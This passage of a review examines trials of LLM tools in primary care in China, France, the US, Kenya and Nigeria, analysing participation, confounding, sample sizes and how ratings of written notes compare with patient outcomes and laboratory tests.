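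Help from staff barely changed the length of the consultation, which averaged 3.17 minutes for patients who had help. The published averages and standard deviations imply that help is unlikely to have changed the average by more than about 18 seconds. This is useful to hospitals that can't spare staff to sit with patients while they type.

Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside it, an increase of 15.3% (interval 3.4 to 27.2). The researchers matched the two groups but did not randomise them, so the doctors who joined the trial may already have worked faster. An increase of this size is still plausible. If a doctor spent 1.1 minutes less on each of two-thirds of 25 patients, that would save about 18 minutes, enough for four or five more consultations at roughly four minutes each.

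It is less clear whether patients got better care. The researchers checked whether doctors were copying PreA's suggestions and found that a classifier could not distinguish the notes of PreA's patients from those of the control group. They take this as evidence that doctors kept thinking for themselves, but it also means that the notes show no sign of better decisions. A shorter consultation helps the patients still waiting, but for the patient in the room it is a proxy outcome that could accompany better or worse care.

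*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another Chinese trial, which randomised 2,202 residents of 11 provinces into two groups. Both groups used a chatbot called P&P Care, but one first got short video lessons on how to use it. The trial did not compare the chatbot with usual care because doctors were scarce and reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

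The primary outcome was awareness of one's own health needs, which evaluators scored from the conversations. Scores averaged 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without, a difference of 0.61 points (95% interval about 0.51 to 0.71, calculated from the published figures). The lessons helped people use the chatbot, but the trial can't show whether either group was better off than with no chatbot. People aged 40 or over gained twice as much from the lessons as younger people (0.76 against 0.38), and rural residents gained less than urban ones.

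Li and colleagues first tested the lessons on simulated patients and found a gain of 1.25 points, about double the gain they later found in real people.

The P&P Care study also reports that automated and human checks found no unsafe or invented statements in any of the chatbot's responses, across more than 2,000 conversations. Mo's doctors found inaccuracies in about 5% of its conversations, so P&P Care's result may be due as much to checks that missed errors as to the chatbot's accuracy.

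In *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) randomised hospital patients with osteoporosis to a chatbot or to traditional teaching. They describe the trial as formative, meant to explore whether the approach is feasible and worth testing further.

A trial in Nigeria is testing a telephone hotline for community health workers. Workers in Kano and Oyo states call a free number from a basic phone, ask a question and hear an answer from a generative AI system, according to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*. GeekWire reports that the trial will run until the workers have logged 3,000 patient encounters. Patients never speak to the system, so the trial belongs with studies of tools for clinicians and can't show how well patients would describe their own symptoms to such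 a system.

### How many people took part

All these studies report how many people they started with, but they begin counting at different points.

| Study | Starting group | Included in the main results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 1,452 urgent care visits | 98 | 7% |
| Mo | 474 people who got the offer | 298 who finished with Mo | 63% |
| PreA | 2,332 people assessed | 2,069 | 89% |
| P&P Care | 2,426 people assessed | 2,113 | 87% |

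The range from 7% to 89% exaggerates how much people's willingness to take part differed. AMIE's starting group includes everyone with an urgent appointment, even those who spoke no English or had no computer. Brodeur and colleagues don't say how many of the 1,452 were eligible, so readers can't calculate the share of eligible patients who took part. The Chinese trials count only people whom research staff had already approached and assessed. Patients waiting in a hospital are also easier to recruit than people at home who have to arrange a video call.

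Low participation matters most when the people who don't take part differ from those who do. More than half of the Boston clinic's urgent visits were by patients over 60, but only 39% of the study's participants said they were 50 or older. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer chats because they typed slowly, took many medicines and had complicated histories. These patients probably have the most to gain from a careful interview before the visit, but a chatbot also has the most chances to make mistakes with them. A clinic that offered AMIE to everyone could not assume that the 90% figure or the absence of safety stops would hold for older patients.

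The total benefit also depends on how many patients use the chatbot. If it shortens each user's consultation by 76 seconds, as PreA did, the average saving across all of a clinic's patients is 68 seconds when 90% of them use it, but about 5 seconds, which clinic staff would hardly notice, when 7% do.

Which of these effects a trial measures depends on when it randomises people. Tao and colleagues randomised people who had already agreed to take part, so their result applies to willing patients. In the French experiment, people could refuse after randomisation. If everyone in both groups had left a rating, the difference in ratings between the groups would have shown the effect of introducing Mo into the service, including for people who refused.

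Researchers can estimate the effect on people who accept the offer of a chatbot by dividing the effect of the offer by the acceptance rate. For Mo's satisfaction score, 0.16 ÷ 0.72 gives about 0.22 points. This assumes the offer made no difference to anyone who did not take it up, which is doubtful here. The 53 people who did not reply had to wait 15 minutes before a doctor took over, which may have made some of them less satisfied.

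To plan its doctors' work, Alan would need to know what share of all conversations Mo would complete. If Alan offered Mo in all 926 eligible conversations and 63% of people again finished, Mo would complete about 580, or 37% of the 1,566 conversations that members started. That is less than half the advertised 81% acceptance rate, and a doctor would still have to review every message.

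## A tool for clinicians in Kenya, tested by rated errors and by patient outcomes

Some of the best evidence on whether an LLM improves patients' health comes from studies of AI Consult, a tool that patients never see. It checks the work of clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who aren't doctors but diagnose and prescribe on their own after about three years of training. Physicians found fewer errors in the notes of clinicians who had the tool, but a randomised trial did not establish that their patients did better.

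### From a button to an automatic check

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians asked for advice by pressing a button in the patient's record and choosing a kind of reply, such as a short summary or a management plan. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians used it in only 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, although use rose from 4% to 47% in that period. Clinicians seem to have liked the replies, since 99.5% of the ratings they left were positive. But in interviews, some said they used the tool only for difficult cases, and others complained of a slow network or the extra typing.

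Clinicians who feel sure of a wrong diagnosis have no reason to press a button for a second opinion. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and assumed he had a cold. She would probably not have asked for a second opinion about a cold, but the newer version showed a yellow alert with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

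The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines). It produces the green, yellow and red signals, and only a red signal interrupts the clinician. Penda had first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

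Penda also had to decide how serious a problem should be before it triggered a red warning, because clinicians start to ignore warnings that appear too often. Early tests produced so many red warnings about missing details in patients' histories that Penda relaxed the rule. The tool might then show no red warning if a clinician did not record how quickly a woman's headache came on.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

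In a study Korom and colleagues reported in 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April, by 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

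The main results cover visits from March onwards. The error rates in this table are calculated from the published reductions.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | about 28% | about 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
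| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The physicians found a treatment error in about half of visits even when the clinician had the tool. But they often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of physicians scored between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference between groups, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the result. But it makes it hard to know how many of these errors would have mattered to a patient.

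The tool's colours only roughly matched the physicians' opinions. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool's last treatment signal was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green.

The results also depended on how hard Penda promoted the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda also ran the software silently for the clinicians without the tool, so it could count unresolved warnings in both groups. At the start of the study, 35% to 40% of visits in each group ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians who ignored warnings, and told everyone with the tool how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. A clinic that installed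 the software without such a campaign might see a smaller benefit.

Seventeen of the study's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how far these interests could have affected the results, but independent confirmation was needed.

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. One explanation they suggest is that clinicians who use AI Consult learn to write notes that meet an LLM's criteria, so another LLM will score those notes highly.

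### A trial that randomised clinicians

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a trial designed to measure the tool's effect on patients. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. These officers saw 9,691 participating patients between April and July 2025.

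This trial was more independent of OpenAI, which had no role in its design or analysis. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and PATH, a global health organisation, sponsored it. But two of its authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool.

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomise groups of patients instead of individuals. Here, each group consisted of one clinical officer's patients. If the researchers had switched the tool on for one patient and off for the next, officers could have applied what they learned from the tool to patients seen without it.

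The disadvantage is that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, the factor by which a cluster trial must be larger than one that randomises individuals:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of patients per officer, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar results are among patients of the same officer. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of about 0.006. Even at that low value, 9,000 patients provide only as much information as 6,000 randomised individually.

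The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) listed, before any patient joined, repeat visits for unresolved problems and emergency care as the main targets.

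Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians from a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which patients' clinicians had used the tool. About 1% of patients were lost to follow-up, whereas about 60% in the earlier study did not answer its follow-up call.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. Although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favoured using it. The 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, so the trial did not establish a difference.

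### How adjustment can reverse a comparison

Adjustment can reverse a result when one group has a larger share of its patients in high-risk clinics than the other. Suppose a trial takes place in two clinics. Patients at clinic B are sicker, and a larger share of the tool group happens to go there.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 10 of 1,250 (0.8%) |
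| Clinic B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 56 of 1,750 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 66 of 3,000 (2.2%) |

In each clinic, the failure rate is a fifth lower with the tool. But the tool group has a higher failure rate overall, because more than half of its patients went to the high-risk clinic, compared with a third of the other group. Comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the results gives an odds ratio of about 0.80, while the raw totals give 1.10.

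The Kenyan trial's enrolment was uneven enough for this to happen. These four clinics had some of the largest imbalances:

| Clinic | Patients without the tool | Patients with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Kawangware | 24 | 329 |
| Pipeline | 585 | 90 |
| Umoja 1 | 723 | 310 |
| Zimmerman | 401 | 1,088 |

Zimmerman supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but under 9% of those in the control group. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The 2025 study reduced this risk by dividing the clinicians within each clinic between the two groups.

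The trial's odds ratio is 1.08 before adjustment and 0.77 after, which implies that patients in the tool group started with odds of failure about 40% higher (1.08 ÷ 0.77). For Zimmerman alone to explain this difference, failure would have to be more than four times as common there as elsewhere. Smaller differences across several clinics are more plausible, but readers can't check because the article's tables don't give the failures at each clinic.

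The statistical model also allows for differences between officers. If a few officers in the tool group had unusually many failures, the model would attribute part of that excess to those officers rather than to the tool.

In a further analysis, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it sounds because, with only about 12 failures per clinic on average, the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall result.

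Because enrolment was so uneven, the adjusted figure is the better estimate, but readers need to see the raw figure too. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the reduction in the odds of failure after adjustment, and the tool group actually had more failures. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the raw percentages, which could lead a reader to conclude that the tool was slightly harmful.

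### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The trial did confirm that the tool improved clinicians' notes. The panel rated notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness, and none of the intervals included 1. OpenAI did not select the Kenyan physicians who rated the notes, which makes the 2025 findings more credible.

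Prescribing hardly changed. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics from officers with the tool and 79% from those without. The odds ratio for correct antibiotic use was 0.86, but its interval ran from 0.48 to 1.55, so the trial can't rule out a substantial change either way. Only 59 patients in the trial received a malaria drug, too few to show much about those prescriptions. The tool made no clear difference to how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or began treating it.

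These results don't fit easily with the better ratings for treatment plans. One reason may be that the prescribing results cover only a few conditions. Another is that, as in the 2025 study, the notes may have improved more than the care.

Agweyu and colleagues also looked at costs in an unplanned analysis. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, while the LLM cost 4 cents per patient. They suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the software and training staff to use it.

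Reviewers did not attribute any of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. Among the patients analysed, 14 in the tool group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the result is compatible with almost twice the odds of serious harm with the tool. The article's summary describes the tool as safe, but it is more accurate to say that the trial found no sign of danger, because it was too small to rule out rare harms, as the article's discussion section states.

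### What clinicians did after a red alert

Better advice can help patients only if clinicians act on it. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged both the advice and the officer's response.

| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
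| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The panel considered 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Officers had rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 they had followed it in part or in full. Very little of the advice was bad, so the panel must often have thought that the officer should have followed more of it.

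Penda had similar problems in 2025. Some clinicians wrote up visits after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, too late for a warning to change the prescription. Others thought some warnings were wrong, such as a red alert for giving an injection to a patient who was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Njeri told Michigan Public that about half the recommendations help her and that the rest are seldom wrong.

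Following every red alert would also carry risks, because about 4% of them contained unsafe or inappropriate advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians used the earlier version. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), most of it a minor concern, and in 67 of those the clinician had followed it at least partly. Follow-up found that the bad advice had harmed no patients. The tool reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 visits, less than double the 67 in which clinicians followed potentially harmful advice.

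The same review found that clinicians made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of visits. That figure doesn't show whether clinicians made changes more often in response to the newer version, because the review included visits of every kind and the trial's panel looked only at red alerts.

These reviews do not show whether patients would have done better if officers had followed more of the good advice. Comparing patients by whether their officers followed it would not settle the question, because officers may find it easier to follow advice about simple problems.

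### How many patients a rare outcome requires

When only 2% of patients have a bad outcome, a trial needs a great many patients to detect an improvement. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% requires 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients in each group.

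| Fall in the failure rate | Patients per group | Patients per group with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 8.0% to 6.0% | 2,600 | 3,800 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial around a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. They write that failures were rarer than expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, exactly as planned. The more important mistake was assuming that the tool would halve the rate. If it actually cut the rate to 1.5%, a trial of this size had only about a one in three chance of detecting the effect.

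At the pace of this trial, enrolling two groups of 16,200 would take between nine and ten months. Hospital stays and deaths are much rarer, and Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial to study them would need more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public reports a figure of about 139,000 from Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors. The article says this many patients are needed to study treatment failures, but the figure fits hospitalisation and death much better, because the formula gives roughly 140,000 patients in total for a 23% reduction in the odds of either, before any allowance for clustering. Enrolling that many at Penda would take more than three years, and the model would probably be out of date by the end.

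Researchers could make a trial smaller by studying patients at higher risk. Detecting the same relative improvement takes about a quarter as many patients when the failure rate is 8% instead of 2% (last row of the table). They could find these patients by running the tool silently for the control group, as Penda did in 2025, and comparing only visits that triggered a red alert. The two groups would not match perfectly, because clinicians who have the tool learn to avoid some of the mistakes that trigger alerts. In the 2025 study, the share of their visits with a red first signal fell from 45% to 35%.

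### A missed benefit, or better notes without better health?

The trial could have missed a small benefit. Besides the adjusted estimate, there are good reasons to think the comparison understated the tool's effect. Penda's clinicians had used the first version in 2024, and half of those in the 2025 study had the second version until four days before the trial began, so some of the control group had probably already learned from the tool. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could share what they learned. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, although results in the 2025 study had improved after Penda's campaign. Penda's standards of care were already fairly high, which left less to improve.

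The outcome may also have missed some of the tool's effects, since a clinician who overlooks a baby's heart defect might cause no visible problem within 14 days. Patients can also return for reasons other than failed treatment. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were more satisfied when they got the medicines they wanted. An officer who followed good advice to withhold an antibiotic might therefore see more patients return, and some of those visits could count as treatment failures.

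But the tool may have improved the notes while doing little for patients, many of whom would have recovered anyway. The trial found no clear change in what officers prescribed, and its most convincing improvements were in ratings of written records. Better notes could help the next clinician who sees the patient, but a 14-day trial would be unlikely to detect that.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool did not reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest. They estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. They still think that better decisions may eventually improve patients' health. Mateen calls the result "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's announcement.

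Checking 1,000 patients with the LLM costs about $40, so if the estimate of five fewer failures is right, each prevented failure costs about $8. At that price, Penda could reasonably keep the tool for its effect on clinicians' work, but it doesn't yet have good evidence to tell patients they will recover better.

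## A tool for health workers in Nigeria, judged by physicians and laboratory tests

In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues found that AI Consult led to better-rated notes but no clear change in treatment failures, so ratings of notes may be a poor guide to care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested such ratings by judging one set of plans in five ways. Health workers in Kano, in northern Nigeria, had written the plans with and without an LLM's help.

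### Two plans for every patient

The study ran from January to May 2025 in two private clinics. Its 21 health workers were community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and are often the main clinician in understaffed public clinics. The study's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* by Abaluck (2025), lists the LLM as o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024.

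A health worker first interviewed the patient and wrote a plan covering the diagnosis, tests, medicines and advice. The software sent the plan to the LLM with instructions to reply as a supervising physician would, in a few short recommendations. The health worker could then revise the plan. Next, a physician independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment. This treatment was never based on the health worker's plans or the LLM's advice, so a bad suggestion could not harm the patient.

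Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. The laboratory ran these tests after the patient went home, so the results could not influence the physician's own decisions. The physician then reviewed the results and rated the health worker's two plans, labelled A and B in random order.

This paired design compares two plans by the same health worker for the same patient, so differences between patients or health workers can't distort the result. It needs far fewer patients than a trial with separate groups. But health workers may learn from the feedback and write better first plans as the study goes on, which would hide some of the benefit. They may also take less care over a first plan when they know help is coming, which would exaggerate the benefit.

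The full sample was 660 patients. Until 25 February, a software error meant that physicians always read the unassisted plan first. They tended to judge the first plan they read more harshly, so the early ratings would have made the tool look better than it was. Abaluck and colleagues discarded those ratings, leaving 491 patients with correctly randomised labels, 450 of whom are in the main analysis of ratings. Laboratory results and direct comparisons between plans don't depend on reading order, so those analyses use all 660 patients.

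### Five yardsticks

| Yardstick | Sample | Effect of the LLM's feedback (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers' own opinion | 642 visits | They said it helped them give better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic physicians who read the notes | 59 patients | 16 percentage points fewer plans with an error (7 to 24 fewer) |
| Physicians who examined the patients | 450 patients | 1 point fewer plans with an error (4 fewer to 2 more) |
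| Agreement with those physicians' plans | 660 patients | 1 point fewer plans lacking a medicine the physician chose (3 fewer to 0.2 more) |
| Laboratory tests for three conditions | 1,416 pairs of patient and condition | 0.4 points fewer wrong treatment decisions (1.2 fewer to 0.4 more) |

The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. A developer who had asked only the health workers or only the academic physicians would have reported a success.

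The health workers reported an error by the LLM in 0.5% of visits. They had to describe each error, which probably discouraged them from reporting errors. In a general questionnaire when they left the study, 10 of 18 agreed that the LLM had made errors.

The physicians who examined the patients found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans, so there was plenty to improve. With the LLM's help, slightly fewer plans lacked a necessary medicine or care instruction, but tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. They judged the two plans equally harmful in about half of cases, and in the rest they preferred the assisted plan only slightly more often. The narrow interval for errors is good evidence that the tool fixed few of the problems these physicians saw.

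The results are much less informative about rare, serious harm. The physicians also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose under each plan. On the scale for adults, which started at zero, an unnecessary malaria drug counted as 20 minutes lost, and failing to give the right antibiotics for septic shock counted as 23 years, the maximum. The average loss under an unassisted plan was about 42 days. The LLM's help reduced it by about six days, but the interval ran from 35 days saved to 23 days lost. Because a few very serious cases can dominate such an average, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) did not make it a primary outcome in their analysis plan, which has the same title as the registry entry. None of the four primary outcomes they chose improved significantly at the usual 5% threshold.

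### Why two groups of physicians disagreed

The academic physicians had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, more than the physicians in the clinics. Two of them rated the plans for each of 59 patients. Abaluck and colleagues had picked patients whose unassisted plan the clinic's physician considered very harmful, or whose two plans got very different ratings. The 16-point improvement therefore doesn't apply to patients in general, but the two groups' opinions are comparable because both rated plans for the same 59 patients.

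| Effect of the LLM's feedback in the same 59 patients | Academic physicians | Clinic physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with an error | 16 points fewer | 4 points fewer |
| Plans that risked long-term harm | 8 points fewer | 7 points fewer |
| Which plan they more often judged less harmful | Assisted, by 25 points | Unassisted, by 7 points |

Only the academic physicians' results are statistically significant. The two estimates of long-term harm are almost the same, and the academic physicians' estimate is more precise partly because two of them rated each patient. The clearest disagreement is over which plan was better overall, where the 32-point gap is hard to explain by chance.

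Much of it seems to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The researchers had told the LLM to treat this as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition, but it didn't always do so. For one patient with a painful leg joint and a blood pressure of 163/107, it put the blood pressure first. It recommended measuring it again and, if the reading was still high, treating it before giving naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure.

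The academic physicians gave such advice more credit than the clinic's physicians did. They may have been right, since they had more training and high blood pressure does its damage over many years. But the clinic's physicians had met the patients, and may have doubted that someone who came about a sore leg would keep taking blood pressure tablets. Ratings can't settle this, so researchers would have to treat such patients and see whether their blood pressure stayed down.

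### Laboratory tests

Laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. In this table, a case counts as found if the plan included the test for a patient who had the condition. A test counts as unneeded if the patient had no relevant symptoms or the result was negative.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Cases found by the unassisted plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
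| Cases found by the assisted plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Cases found by the physician | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Unneeded tests in the unassisted plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Unneeded tests in the assisted plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Unneeded tests in the physician's plan | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The LLM's advice led to fewer unneeded malaria tests but more unneeded tests for the other two conditions. It had little room to improve the detection of malaria, because the study took place in the dry season and the health workers had already ordered tests for 13 of the 15 cases. They had missed 45 cases of anaemia, but a net increase of 24 tests found only one of them. Testing 24 eligible adults at random would have found two or three. These numbers are too small to show that the LLM chose patients worse than chance, but they are not evidence that it chose well.

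The one malaria case lost after the LLM's feedback was due to a health worker's mistake. The LLM had advised confirming a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

The physicians also missed most cases of anaemia and urinary infection. A change in how closely a plan matches the physician's therefore doesn't always mean the plan got better or worse, which is a good reason to run laboratory tests as well. However, tests for three conditions can't show whether the LLM improved the treatment of a sore leg or a headache.

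### What happened to the advice

In response to the LLM's feedback, health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of plans, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. To find out why the plans came no closer to the physicians' plans, the researchers had another model, GPT-5, classify every recommendation and check whether the health worker had followed it.

The LLM recommended about 3.75 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had an unclear effect. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. The follow rates below are calculated from the published averages.

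| Subject of the recommendation | Followed, if it brought the plan closer | Followed, if it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Overall, health workers were barely more likely to follow a helpful recommendation than an unhelpful one. They did better with prescriptions and advice to patients, where they rejected many of the unhelpful suggestions. They followed helpful and unhelpful suggestions about laboratory tests at nearly the same rate, and more than half of the LLM's suggestions about tests were unhelpful by this measure.

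Better filtering of the LLM's recommendations would have achieved little by itself, because the LLM never addressed most of the differences between the health workers' prescriptions and the physician's. On average, an unassisted plan contained 1.7 medicines that the physician did not prescribe and lacked 1.1 that the physician did, a total of about 2.7 differences. The LLM made only about 0.5 helpful recommendations on prescriptions per patient. A health worker who followed all of these and ignored the rest would have removed roughly a fifth of the differences, or somewhat more if swapping one medicine for another fixed two at once.

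These figures depend on GPT-5's classification. In slides from September 2025, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) gave a preliminary count of 2.8 suggestions per patient instead of 3.75. But in that count too, about half of the suggestions brought the plan closer to the physician's, so the general pattern doesn't depend on the exact method.

Poor records explain part of the problem. The researchers combined each health worker's plan with the physician's description of the patient's symptoms and examination, and ran the LLM again. Helpful suggestions about tests rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and unhelpful ones fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Suggestions about prescriptions hardly changed. Even with the physician's description, the LLM made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the health worker's plan away from the physician's.

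The LLM also made more than one recommendation per patient for getting better information from the history or examination, such as inspecting a joint for swelling. Health workers followed only about a fifth of these, although the study was designed so that the patient was still there to answer questions.

### Why a better note can mislead its reader

Suppose the woman with the sudden headache visits a clinic, and the health worker writes "headache since lunch" and prescribes paracetamol. The LLM suggests recording her blood pressure, advising her to rest and drink water, and telling her to come back if the pain gets worse. A physician reading only the notes would probably rate the revised one higher because it is fuller and more careful. But a physician who had asked her how the pain began would know she needed to go to hospital at once, and might judge the two plans equally dangerous.

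The LLM and the reader can miss the same things because both rely on what the health worker wrote down. An LLM is also good at adding what a reader expects to see in a note, whether or not it matters to the patient.

Studies that assess only written answers tend to show large gains in completeness. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Moosa, Malumi and colleagues (2025) had 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Lagos answer 15 common health questions with and without ChatGPT-3.5. Four clinicians who did not know which answers were written with ChatGPT preferred the assisted ones on every measure. Completeness and empathy improved most, while safety, which was already high, barely changed. No patients were involved, so nobody could check whether a fuller answer suited the person asking. The model and the task also differed from those in Kano,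 so the contrast between the two results is only suggestive.

The Kano results don't prove that missing information misled the academic physicians. They had the clinic physician's note and the test results as well as the health worker's plans, so they could see much of what the health worker had missed. They lacked only what the clinic physician had noticed but not written down. GPT-5 never met the patients either, and it found almost no difference in harm between assisted and unassisted plans, so judging from text doesn't always favour the LLM. The study shows that the choice of judge can change the conclusion, but not which judge was right.

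### How far the results reach

The blinding was imperfect. Physicians who guessed which plan was the assisted one were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They tended to rate plans higher when they believed them to be assisted, so any bias probably made the tool look better. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

The clinic's physicians also had more information than the health workers, including test results, which makes the health workers' plans look worse. But this affects the assisted and unassisted plans equally, so it doesn't explain why the assisted ones were hardly better.

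A bigger limitation is that the health workers knew they were not treating anyone. In normal work they might consider the LLM's advice more carefully, or face patients who demand a particular drug. In 77% of visits they said they would have referred the patient to a physician outside the study, and for those patients a prompt referral may matter more than the details of the plan. Sautmann and colleagues add that these health workers were better trained than average. Less experienced ones might benefit more, but might also record less information for the LLM to use.

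The study tested one model, o1-mini, with one prompt in two clinics, and much stronger models have since replaced it. A current model might give fewer unhelpful suggestions, although its advice would still depend on what the health worker asked and recorded. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That conclusion is reasonable for the tool they tested, but the evidence is too narrow to support it for every such tool.

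### Clinicians who check answers from text

Doctors who check a chatbot's answers, like those at Sankara, are usually in a similar position to someone reading a health worker's note. If the patient left out something important, even a careful panel of doctors could approve a wrong answer.

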